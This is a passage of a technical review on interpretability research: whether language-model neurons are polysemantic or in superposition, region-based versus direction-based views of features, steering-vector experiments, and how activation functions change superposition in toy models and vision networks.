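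Other researchers still treat neurons as polysemantic. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) assume that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context. They add that even a perfect list of features wouldn't make the weights readable. Features in different layers are connected through the narrow residual stream, so two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. One would expect the same problem under Linsefors's view, since it places superposition in the stream.

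### How much neurons matter and what they contribute

The following month, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) published measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero for each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

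Most weak activations therefore have little effect on the average prediction, but this result is also consistent with superposition. If features share neurons, many weak activations would be interference, and removing them should do little harm. The average loss is also a poor test for rare features, because a feature that matters for one token in a hundred thousand could disappear without a visible effect. The toy model puts rare features into superposition first.

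Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons activate each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped these circuits into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. This is a better test than looking at the inputs alone, because inputs that seem unrelated may lead to the same computation. Some neurons were still polysemantic, including one that usually concerned Colorado but had a rare mode for tornadoes.

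AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions by giving them to another model. The model distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It also simulated the neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that could be undone. The second test is harder because a vague description of a neuron's topic might be enough to recognise a passage but not to predict the neuron's activation on each token.

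Another way to judge a neuron is by its output. Each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that this output contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated kinds of prompts: those about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and those about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds the token "John". An automated description based on what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

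Shone and Dunlap seldom found neurons whose output vectors pointed partly towards one concept and partly towards an unrelated one, which counts against a simple form of superposition. Such a neuron would add both concepts whenever it was active, leaving other neurons to cancel the unwanted one. However, Shone and Dunlap's figure concerns one neuron at a time, and a feature could still be a pattern across many neurons that each contribute a recognisable part of it.

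Their results on factual recall suggest that such patterns are common. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and the neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Knowledge can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be readable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

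In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons directly with sparse autoencoder features. They used a task in which Llama 3.1 8B has to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "have" instead of "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the top ones, and replaced the activations of the rest with averages. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained.

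A circuit of roughly 100 to 200 neurons reproduced the preference almost completely, and removing those neurons almost eliminated it. The circuits were about as small as those made from sparse autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse because they used the MLP layer's output, where the neurons' contributions have already been summed in the coordinates of the residual stream. Circuits built from those coordinates needed about a hundred times as many units.

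Arora and colleagues suggest the difference arises because the activation function makes the neuron axes special, while none acts on the output coordinates. The comparison supports this explanation because the same layer looks sparse in one set of coordinates but not the other. It doesn't test whether the activation function caused the sparsity, which would require training models with different functions. The task is also narrow, because the averages supply everything the sentences have in common and the circuit only has to carry the difference between singular and plural.

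### Larger models use more neurons per token

Predicting ordinary text takes far more neurons than choosing between two verbs. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the group inneratom-ai measured how many neurons it takes in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each token, they kept the most active neurons and set the rest to zero. They looked for the smallest share of neurons that limited the rise in loss to 2.9%, the figure from Tigges and colleagues.

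In all four families of dense models, which run every neuron on every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many per token.

| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
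|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Explaining every part of one prediction would therefore require examining more neurons in a larger model, even though a larger share of the model would be irrelevant. But many questions about a model concern a single behaviour, and a few hundred neurons may be enough to answer those.

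The results also show that the model Tigges and colleagues chose is a favourable case. Their 92.2% excludes a shared expert, a group of neurons that runs on every token, which they left untouched. inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when that expert is included, instead of 7.8%. If all the active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them.

The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, an expert's neurons activated most strongly on only a few distinct tokens, mainly because the router sent similar tokens to the same expert. Sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method instead made the neurons look almost as selective. The group hasn't run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, whose router depends much less on the token it receives.

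The number of neurons needed doesn't determine how many features are present. If Gemma 3's largest model needs 286,000 neurons for a token, it could be using 286,000 features with one neuron each, or 28,600 features with ten neurons each. The measurement would be the same in both cases, even though the second could involve superposition and the first might not.

### Whether readable neurons rule out superposition

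A layer can have few active neurons and still have a great deal of superposition. Suppose each of 10,000 features turns on a random set of 5 neurons out of 1,000, and 10 features are present at a time. At most 50 neurons, or 5% of the layer, are on, yet there are ten times as many features as neurons. If each feature has a readout that responds only when all 5 of its neurons are on, the 10,000 readouts together would produce about one false response in every 440 inputs. Each neuron takes part in about 50 features, so the layer would be highly polysemantic despite its sparse activations. The example shows only that a layer can store features this way, not that its neurons could compute them.

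Finding that each neuron has only one role would rule out that arrangement, at least if the 50 features were unrelated. But it wouldn't rule out superposition altogether, because describing each neuron doesn't show how many features the neurons represent together.

The earlier example of three features in two units shows that neurons can be individually interpretable while the layer is still in superposition, once nonlinear readers are allowed. Suppose one neuron responds to mammals and the other to animals that live in the sea. A whale activates both, a dog only the first, and a shark only the second. Each neuron has a single, easily described role, yet the next layer's ReLU units can recover "whale", "dog" and "shark" separately, provided that dogs and sharks don't appear together. The three directions overlap and outnumber the neurons, so they meet the definition of superposition that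 Prieto and colleagues proposed.

Someone who believes that each neuron already represents one feature could reply that the layer has only two features, "mammal" and "lives in the sea", and that the next layer computes "whale" from them. Counting "whale" as a third feature also fits the activations, and neither description makes the neurons hard to interpret. The disagreement matters more when a neuron responds to unrelated things, because describing each neuron then no longer explains why the combination means what it does.

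## The view that features belong to regions, not to directions

A neuron or direction in a ReLU network may not keep its meaning from one input to the next, although people debating whether neurons are readable mostly assume that it does. The network computes a single affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) on all inputs that share an activation pattern, and a different one on inputs with another pattern. This is why raising x₁ had opposite effects at two points in the earlier three-unit network.

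Black, Sharkey and colleagues argue in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* that a direction has a reliable meaning only within a region of activation space, or within a group of similar regions. If so, some apparent superposition may come from describing a nonlinear network as if it were linear.

Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle in two dimensions. A sparse autoencoder can only add up directions, so it might use twelve overlapping directions for twelve stretches of the circle. A researcher would then count twelve features in two dimensions, although the network represents a single quantity. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, describe how methods that look for directions scatter a curved concept over many of them without showing that they belong together. Polysemantic neurons can similarly be mistaken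 for evidence of superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists nonlinear representations as one way for neurons to be polysemantic without superposition.

### Regions and their codes

Each ReLU unit in a layer divides the layer's input space with a flat boundary and is active on one side and inactive on the other. Together, the units divide the space into flat-sided regions called polytopes. Units in later layers add more boundaries, which bend where they cross the earlier ones.

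Black and colleagues label each region with a "spline code", its activation pattern across a chosen set of layers. Two neighbouring regions differ in one unit, so their affine maps are similar unless that unit has unusually large weights. The number of units that differ between two codes is therefore a rough measure of how differently the network treats two inputs. Black and colleagues propose that a feature is a group of nearby regions with similar maps.

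This view modifies the idea that features are directions. Within one region the network is affine, so directions work there as they would in a linear network. Nearby regions also tend to contain vectors that point in similar directions. The two views differ when the same direction passes through regions with very different affine maps.

### What the polytope experiments found

Black and colleagues tested the idea on the image classifier InceptionV1 and the small language model GPT-2 small. In one experiment, they multiplied all of InceptionV1's hidden activations for a picture of a cougar by a growing factor. This kept the direction of the activation vector the same, but the network's answer changed from cougar to cheetah.

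The change shows that a vector's length matters as well as its direction, but it isn't clear evidence for regions. If a ReLU network has no biases, doubling its input doubles its output, so scaling could never change the answer. But scaling can change the answer of even a linear network if it has biases. For example, if the score for cougar is s + 3 and the score for cheetah is 2s, where s is the scaling factor, cheetah has the higher score once s exceeds 3. Lee Sharkey makes the same point geometrically: if every boundary passed through the origin, each region would extend outwards without limit and would essentially be a direction.

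Next, the researchers grouped activations with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters of points. Most clusters had one recognisable meaning, such as a type of animal in InceptionV1 or strings of DNA in GPT-2 small. They then clustered the spline codes, using the number of differing units as the distance, and again found meaningful groups, including one for decimal points and one for spans of time.

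So the activation pattern contains a good deal of information about meaning, even without the sizes of the activations. But this is weak evidence against the view that features are directions. As Black and colleagues note, any network that computes a fairly smooth function will treat nearby activations similarly, so small clusters should be meaningful however the network stores its features. Clustering also puts each activation in exactly one group, so a group for "decimal points in numbers" could be a single feature or several features that occur together.

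In a more demanding test, Black and colleagues checked whether individual directions change meaning across regions. They extracted 64 directions from one layer of GPT-2 small using non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates activations as sums of non-negative parts, and compared these directions with the clusters of spline codes. Most of the directions had a single meaning, and the same procedure found such directions in InceptionV1. They conclude that some directions are coherent across all the regions of a layer. This counts against the strongest version of their view, though 64 directions can only cover the most prominent patterns, and rare features might behave differently.

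They also tested whether boundaries separate images by meaning. For pairs of images, they measured boundary density by counting the units that differed between the two spline codes and dividing by the distance between the activations. In the trained network, boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between those of the same class. The difference was small but statistically clear, grew towards the output, and was absent from an untrained network.

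This result fits superposition just as well. Black and colleagues predicted it partly because ReLU boundaries suppress interference between overlapping features, as in the toy model. Dense boundaries between classes could mean that each side has its own features, or that both sides share the same overlapping directions and the network is filtering out interference between them.

Their last prediction was less successful. If regions determine where a direction keeps its meaning, scaling a vector should change the network's answer where the vector crosses many boundaries. The researchers found a dense shell of boundaries roughly halfway between the activation and the origin, even for vectors of random noise. But when they scaled activations up, the answer often changed far from the origin, where boundaries were sparse. We would expect this from the cougar arithmetic, because two scores can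 cross within a single region. The researchers say they are not sure that the benefits of describing networks by regions outweigh the drawbacks.

### One steering vector, four tasks

More recent evidence comes from steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Steering usually relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which treats features as directions that can be added together. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) divides this hypothesis into two properties. A model represents several features together by adding their vectors, and it represents a more intense feature, or greater confidence in it, with a longer vector.

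Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, challenges both properties with experiments on common language models. Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, when added at four different lengths. Each length produced only its own task. Hewitt also found two vectors that steer towards different tasks but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

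Regions could explain the first result. If s is the distance along a direction, three ReLU units can compute

ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + ReLU(s − 2)

This function rises from 0 at s = 0 to 1 at s = 1, then falls back to 0 at s = 2 and stays there. A copy shifted by 2 peaks at s = 3. A layer can therefore respond to one length but not to another, so a single direction can have a different effect in each region it crosses.

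But linear features could produce the same behaviour if the model simply acts on whichever task has the highest score. Suppose the scores for the four tasks depend on the vector's length α as follows:

| Task | Score | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2α − 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 4α − 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 6α − 9 | −3 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| 4 | 8α − 16 | −8 | 0 | 8 | 16 |

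Each length has a different winner, even though every score rises steadily with α. Adding two vectors can also change the winner. Suppose one vector adds 20, 0 and 15 to the scores of three tasks, and another adds 0, 20 and 15. The first task wins with the first vector alone, and the second task wins with the second. Together the vectors add 20, 20 and 30, so the third task wins, even though the scores add exactly. A language model's softmax similarly gives the highest-scoring token the most probability at each step.

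Hewitt's results therefore show that a model's behaviour doesn't follow the two properties, but behaviour alone can't show whether its internal features do. In either case, someone who has tested a steering vector at one length can't assume that lengthening it will produce more of the same behaviour, and anyone who combines two vectors in a safety measure needs to test the combination.

Changing the length of a steering vector changes the direction of the total activation. If the residual stream has a length of 10 and the steering vector is perpendicular to it, adding the vector at lengths of 5, 10 and 20 rotates the activation by about 27, 45 and 63 degrees. Most transformer layers rescale the activation to a standard length before using it, so they respond mainly to the change in angle. *A geometric account of activation steering through angle* discusses methods that rotate activations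 without changing their length and that have steered models better on several benchmarks. The four lengths in Hewitt's experiment may therefore act as four directions.

It is also unclear whether models use such vectors themselves. Gradient descent can search thousands of coordinates for a vector that meets four requirements, and the vector it finds may not resemble anything that occurs in the model on ordinary text. Hewitt replies that averages of activations and sparse autoencoder directions are no more natural, and that vectors from gradient descent steer better. Hewitt also says that critics who rely on naturalness should define it.

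That is a fair reply to people who use steering to control models. It is less convincing as an argument about what models represent, because that question is about the activations they produce without intervention. One could check whether those activations reach the four lengths along Hewitt's vector, and whether the text at each length matches the corresponding task.

Some networks learn to use length in this way without any steering. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences. The smallest, with 48 or 64 hidden units, stored tokens from different positions at different scales, like the layers of an onion, so any one direction passed through several layers. Interventions that changed stored tokens on this assumption worked about 90% of the time. Networks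 with 128 or more units learned a separate linear subspace for each position. These results show that training can produce meanings that depend on scale, at least when hidden units are scarce, though the networks were not transformers.

### Why directions may still be the right units

The best evidence for directions is that researchers can often read a concept from a language model with a linear probe, or change the model's output predictably by adding a vector. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the empirical support for approximately linear concepts as overwhelming. Hewitt accepts that probes and additive steering work well, and that some directions may be truly linear, but denies that researchers can take this for granted.

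Linearity also doesn't require the whole network to be linear. Anthropic's two properties concern how features combine within a layer, and they don't constrain what the next layer does with them. Suppose a model has one direction for "contains the word *good*" and another for "contains the word *not*". Adding the first makes a positive review more likely in most sentences and less likely after "not". The direction has the same meaning in every region, but its effect varies because the next layer computes a nonlinear function of the two features. For the same reason, the varying gradients in the three-unit network are not evidence against features being directions.

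This definition also covers features with more than one dimension, such as the days of the week arranged in a ring. Each point on the ring defines a ray from the origin, and moving outwards along it makes that day more intense without turning it into another day. The circle for the time of day would therefore also be linear in this sense, although counting its directions would still exaggerate the number of features. The definition rules out Csordás and colleagues' onions, however. Anthropic acknowledges that if representations generally failed to be linear in this sense, researchers would have to reconsider basic questions such as how to interpret weights.

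Shone and Dunlap add some evidence that directions have stable meanings. They moved the outputs of individual neurons to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Each layer places its own boundaries in the residual stream, so meanings would probably change more often if they depended strongly on those boundaries.

The transformer's architecture doesn't guarantee linear behaviour, although some researchers expect it because the residual stream is additive. In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, Hewitt rejects this reasoning because a vector added at one layer changes the input to every later layer, and those layers respond nonlinearly. Hewitt suggests that the additive connections may make it easier for training to find functions that carry additive changes forward. If so, directions work because of what models learn, and a model could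 learn to represent a particular feature in another way.

Failures of steering aren't necessarily evidence for regions either, because superposition also predicts side effects. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in two dimensions, where changing one inevitably changes others. *Signatures of Steerability* notes that a vector estimated from a limited set of examples can include other concepts that happened to occur in those examples.

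### Whether regions can serve as units

Regions describe a ReLU network exactly, but there are far too many to examine individually. A layer with 100 ReLU units reading a 10-dimensional input can have up to about 19 trillion activation patterns. Language models have thousands of units per layer and dozens of layers, so two different texts will seldom share a pattern, and a list of regions would be little more than a list of inputs.

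Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for larger regions. They took the residual streams for two prompts after the first layer, gradually changed one into the other, and measured how the output changed. For prompts with different continuations, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. Along the way, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer of a small Qwen2 model switched sign, but the path appeared to cross only one boundary that was important to the output.

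These stable regions were absent from untrained models and became sharper with training and, in the models tested, with size. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, though not in Gemma. They suggest that the regions correspond to differences in meaning, but the last token of the prompt may explain much of this correspondence. In a larger sample, prompt pairs with a gradual change consistently ended in the same token, while pairs with a sharp jump ended in different ones.

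Stable regions are also compatible with superposed directions. If later neurons have thresholds that filter out interference, a small push in any direction should have little effect unless it crosses a threshold. The simplest large group of regions is the set of all regions where a particular unit is on, and a direction and a cut-off define that set.

Shafran and colleagues chose their regions from the data instead. They fitted between 1,000 and 32,000 overlapping clusters to the residual streams of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, and gave each cluster ten directions of its own. The method describes an activation as its cluster's centre plus an offset along these local directions. For instance, one cluster centred on the word "National", and its local directions separated sports leagues from government committees.

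Measured by size, about 96% of the parts in these descriptions were interpretable in context, compared with 29% for sparse autoencoders. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the new method uses only two parts per activation and the researchers judged the offsets with a different test. Moving activations towards a cluster's centre steered the models better than sparse autoencoder directions did in most settings, roughly doubling the median score in Gemma. Prompting and a supervised steering method did better still.

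This shows that the number of regions can be small enough to be practical, but not that activation functions create them. The clusters are based on where activations fall in the residual stream, regardless of which units are active. The method also still needs directions. On a test of identifying which answer position a model internally represented, accuracy for Gemma fell from 80% to 39% when the researchers used only the cluster centres. With 32,000 clusters, the method has 320,000 local directions, although directions in different clusters needn't interfere because most activations belong mainly to one cluster.

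### How to tell region-dependent meaning from superposed directions

Finding two meanings in almost the same direction wouldn't settle whether features belong to regions or to directions. Garg and colleagues prove that linear readouts can separate features whose directions are nearly parallel, if the vectors are long enough. For example, the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) are about 1 degree apart, but the readout (0.005, 0.5) gives 1 for the first and 0 for the second, so the two features don't interfere.

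A better test would fit a linear probe for a feature on inputs from one group of regions and apply it to another group. If the probe still works but the feature's effect on the output has changed, the direction still represents the feature and only the later computation differs. If the probe fails, either other features are interfering, as they would under superposition, or the feature is represented differently in the new regions. Interference could be predicted from the other features present, because the overlap wᵢ · wⱼ between two directions is the same in every region. If the same features, at known strengths, produced errors that followed a different rule in each region, superposed directions couldn't explain them.

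For steering, the equivalent test is to measure internal readings for all four of Hewitt's tasks as the vector gets longer. If each reading rises or falls steadily while the task that dominates the output changes, the features are behaving linearly and competing for the output. If a reading rises and then falls, as in the example with three ReLU units, the effect of the direction depends on the region. The test needs readings from later layers as well as the layer where the vector is added, because a linear reading at that layer must change steadily whatever the later layers do.

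Making the network wider would be less informative. It should reduce superposition by giving features more dimensions, but the recurrent networks also stopped relying on scale alone when they had more units. Having too few dimensions may therefore encourage both overlapping directions and meanings that depend on the region.

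## What happens to superposition when the activation function is changed

If nonlinearity causes superposition, changing the activation function while keeping the data and the width fixed should change how many features a network represents. Researchers can test this in toy models because they know what the features are, and the number does change. But the results for some functions conflict, and nobody appears to have run the test on a transformer.

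### From ReLU to linear in small steps

Raising Leaky ReLU's slope for negative inputs, α, from 0 to 1 gradually changes it from ReLU to a linear function. In *Controlling Superposition*, Thomas Walker applied Leaky ReLU to the output of a toy model with five features and two dimensions. The network represented all five features at α = 0 and only two at α = 1, the same contrast that Elhage and colleagues had found between ReLU and linear networks. Between these values, superposition decreased gradually as α rose.

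Walker doesn't report repeated runs, but the case of two rare features in one dimension suggests that the pattern is no accident. Suppose the features have opposite directions of squared length s, and only one of them is present, with value f. Its own reader outputs sf, and the other reader outputs −αsf instead of 0. The best choice of s is 1/(1 + α²). Ignoring the rare inputs that contain both features, the loss from storing both, as a fraction of the loss from leaving one out, is then

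2α²/(1 + α²)

This is 0 for ReLU, 0.02 at a slope of 0.1, 0.4 at 0.5 and 1 for a linear network. Overlap therefore lowers the loss at every slope below 1 if the features are equally important. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, storing the second lowers the loss only when α² is below 2I/(1 + I). A feature half as important as the first is therefore worth storing only below a slope of about 0.82, and one a tenth as important only below about 0.43. Features of different importance should disappear one at a time as the slope rises.

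Walker also trained networks on examples that combined one of three colours with one of two shapes, such as a red square. These five features vary in only three independent ways, because every example has exactly one colour and one shape. A linear network with biases can therefore reconstruct them exactly from three dimensions. In Walker's networks, a higher slope clearly increased the loss in two dimensions but had much less effect in three or more. This result, like the circles that Prieto and colleagues found in both linear and ReLU networks, suggests that toy models with independent features overstate how much the activation function matters for correlated data.

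### Surveys of many functions

Two MIT students, Lad and Kostolansky, compared ReLU with five other functions in *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models* (2023). They changed only the toy model's output function, and tested 2 features in 1 dimension, 10 in 5, and 200 in 20. With GELU and SiLU, usually no more than two features shared a dimension, and one feature dominated the other. When features were very rare, these functions gave more features their own dimension than ReLU did. The tanh model behaved almost like a linear one, while with sigmoid all the features overlapped as soon as they were even slightly sparse.

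A second survey, which its author posted on a forum as a small exploration, covered 26 functions besides ReLU. Much of its ranking follows from one number. If two features have opposite directions of length 1 and only one is present at full strength, the other's reader receives −1 and should output 0. With no bias, the outputs are:

| Function | Output for an input of −1 | Superposition in the second survey |
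|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | the baseline |
| Leaky ReLU (slope 0.01) | −0.01 | among the most |
| GELU | −0.16 | among the most, but less than ReLU for rare features |
| SiLU | −0.27 | similar to GELU |
| ELU | −0.63 | less |
| Tanh | −0.76 | very little |
| SELU | −1.11 | very little |

SELU is a scaled version of ELU, a function that curves towards a negative limit instead of zero. SELU makes the interference slightly larger than a linear output would. The survey's author suggests much the same explanation, that functions mask interference less when they let negative values through.

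Softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), doesn't fit in the table because its output is always positive. To output 0.01 for an absent feature, it needs a weighted input of about −4.6. Interference of +1 then raises the output only to 0.03, and interference of −1 lowers it to 0.004. The strong negative bias it needs therefore filters out interference of both signs, but also distorts weak features. This may be why Softplus produced some of the most superposition in the survey, affecting every feature regardless of importance.

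The ranking may not carry over to real networks. In the toy model, the output has to equal the feature's value, which fixes the scale of the function's input. In an MLP layer, by contrast, the incoming weights can be ten times larger and the outgoing weights ten times smaller. An input of −1 then contributes −0.18 through SELU instead of −1.11, and almost nothing through GELU. A real network can therefore make these functions behave more like ReLU. It can't do this with Leaky ReLU, because Leaky ReLU's output scales with its input. This makes Walker's comparison a cleaner test of nonlinearity than a comparison of smooth functions.

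The surveys' results for sigmoid conflict. Lad and Kostolansky's survey and the second survey both found a great deal of superposition, but the second survey's author suspected a bug. When that author repeated the work with different code, sigmoid produced little superposition beyond opposite pairs.

The results for functions with harder edges are also inconsistent. The author found that replacing smooth curves with straight segments generally reduced or delayed superposition, but also suggested that ReLU's sharp bend encourages it. ReLU6, which caps ReLU's output at 6, made no significant difference in the survey but produced little superposition in the repeat. The target values never exceed 1, so the cap should almost never take effect. Any difference between ReLU and ReLU6 is therefore probably due to random variation or to how the author judged the results, and the same may be true of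 similarly sized differences between other functions.

Both surveys rely heavily on looking at plots of the overlaps between directions, and neither reports results over many random seeds. Lad and Kostolansky also plot a numerical measure, which gives nearly 20 features per dimension for sigmoid, but the maximum possible with 200 features in 20 dimensions is 10. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that the usual measure of this kind, the total squared length of the feature directions divided by the number of dimensions, changes when the weights are rescaled. An average squared length of 2 would be enough to raise the measure from 10 to 20. Sigmoid encourages long directions because its weighted input has to rise from about −4.6 to 4.6 to take the output from 0.01 to 0.99.

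The second survey concludes that large differences in superposition made little difference to the loss, so one might remove some superposition without raising the loss much. But the recorded losses were only 0.0001 to 0.001. When each feature is present one time in a thousand, outputting zero for everything gives an average squared error of about 0.0003 per feature. Losses this small can be close together even if one network has learned far more than another.

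### Feature capacity and a quadratic activation function

In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) analysed networks with a quadratic activation function, which squares its input and never switches off. They describe the results in terms of a feature's capacity, the fraction of a dimension it receives. Shi and colleagues note that capacity is the same as the dimensionality D that Elhage and colleagues defined, which is 1 for a feature with its own dimension and 1/2 for one in an opposite pair. If the features are independent and have equal variance, capacity is also the squared correlation between a feature and its linear readout, wᵢ · h. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

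The activation function doesn't appear in the formula for D, so capacity shows only how the network divides its dimensions, not how well a nonlinear reader recovers a feature. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) trained 3,200 ReLU toy models with 1,024 features and found that nearly all used almost all the available capacity. They didn't vary the activation function, but if networks with other functions also use up the total capacity, changing the function can only change how the features share it.

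The task in the quadratic model is to compute a single number, Σ vᵢxᵢ², where xᵢ is the value of feature i and vᵢ is its importance. The network has fewer neurons than features. It adds up the squares of its neurons' weighted inputs, plus a bias. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, and with the best bias, the average loss is

L = (k − 1) Σ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)², with the second sum over all pairs i ≠ j

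Here k is the kurtosis, which rises as features become rarer. The two parts resemble the feature benefit and interference of the linear toy model. Sparsity multiplies both equally in the linear model but increases only the first part in the quadratic model, so interference becomes smaller relative to the benefit.

Squaring a sum such as ax₁ + bx₂ produces a cross term, 2abx₁x₂, which is zero unless both features are present. The interference therefore causes errors only when features occur together. The same is true of opposite pairs with a ReLU, but squaring involves no threshold.

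Scherlis and colleagues found the best allocation by comparing how much each feature would reduce the loss if it received slightly more capacity. This marginal benefit must be equal for features that share dimensions, because otherwise moving capacity from one to another would lower the loss. A feature gets a full dimension if its marginal benefit is still above this shared value at a capacity of 1, and no capacity if its marginal benefit is below the shared value even at 0. Features share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above the threshold of 3 mentioned earlier. If their values are spread evenly around zero, they must be present less than 60% of the time to meet this condition.

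With six such features and three neurons, their formulas give the following results for one feature when the other five have an importance of 1:

| Probability of being present | Ignored if importance is below | Full dimension if importance is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.5 |

As in the ReLU toy model, rarer features share dimensions over a wider range of importance. Scherlis and colleagues also trained networks with ReLU and GELU on their task, changing the function in the target to match. In each case, the networks switched abruptly between ignoring a feature and giving it a full dimension when features were fairly common, but changed gradually, through sharing, when features were rare. This is good evidence that sharing requires curvature but not a zeroing threshold.

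The geometry carries over less well. The quadratic loss depends only on the square of the overlap between features, so opposite directions lose the advantage they have with a ReLU. The superposed features formed one large group instead of separate pairs, triangles or pentagons. But the geometry also depends on the task. Scherlis and colleagues found that features often had a capacity close to 1/2 on Anthropic's reconstruction task, whereas capacity changed smoothly on their own task.

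Sharing capacity in the quadratic model is also a weaker condition than superposition as Prieto and colleagues define it, because the features don't have to be distinguishable. If all the features have equal importance, a single neuron that computes (x₁ + x₂ + …)² gives the right answer whenever only one is present. Every feature gets some capacity, but the neuron's output doesn't contain enough information for a later layer to identify which one was present.

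### Changing the function in trained networks

Walker also replaced ReLU with Leaky ReLU in a trained InceptionV1, one block at a time, assuming that this would reduce accuracy more in blocks with more superposition. Accuracy fell most for an early block with few neurons and a later block with known polysemantic neurons, and least for the last block. When Walker made the block with known polysemantic neurons fully linear, the network classified 1,093 of 4,096 images as "buckle".

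Walker suggests that the last block needs little superposition because it has more neurons than the network has classes. If so, the unreadable neurons that Cammarata described at the end of the original InceptionV1 must have another explanation. But the last block would probably be harmed less anyway, because the changed values pass through fewer later layers.

One of Walker's experiments shows why the damage from changing an activation function after training is a poor measure of superposition. A network with three inputs and eight hidden neurons had to distinguish points in an inner sphere from points in a surrounding shell. Changing the activation function's slope after training harmed the network considerably, although a three-dimensional input gives little reason to expect superposition. The network needed the nonlinearity to draw a curved boundary, so sensitivity to the activation function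 can reflect any nonlinear computation.

Training networks from scratch with each function avoids this problem. Walker trained autoencoders on handwritten digits with slopes from 0 to 1 at the bottleneck, and the reconstruction error was about the same for every slope. Networks trained with higher slopes were less affected by later changes of slope, which Walker interprets as a sign of less superposition. But this could also be because a network trained with ReLU has never had negative values in that layer, so it has not learned to handle them. Nobody knows the true features of these images, and Walker didn't count how many the networks represented.

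Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment with more realistic image classifiers, in *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*. They added SoLU, which amplifies large activations relative to small ones, followed by layer normalisation, which rescales the result. Accuracy fell by nearly 50% in MobileNetV2 and V3 but by only about 1% in ConvNeXt. They conclude that the MobileNets depend on interference and ConvNeXt doesn't.

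Another of their results casts doubt on this conclusion. In a third design, MobileNeXt, the same addition reduced accuracy by 42% with the original batch normalisation but by only 4% with layer normalisation, so the damage depends heavily on how SoLU interacts with the rest of the network. They also measured the similarity between the network's feature maps, which are the outputs of its individual channels. In MobileNetV3, the maps became more alike with SoLU, which is hard to reconcile with SoLU simply removing overlap. However, this measure compares channels and doesn't count the features they represent.

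### The missing experiment in transformers

*Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) compares GELU and SiLU in small transformers with gated layers. One task was modular addition, where the natural features are waves of different frequencies. A measure of how concentrated each neuron was on particular frequencies was 0.17 with both functions. This is a weak test because GELU and SiLU are very similar. The task may also be unsuitable. Bereska and colleagues estimated that networks trained on algorithmic tasks had no more features than neurons even when compressed, probably because the inputs aren't sparse.

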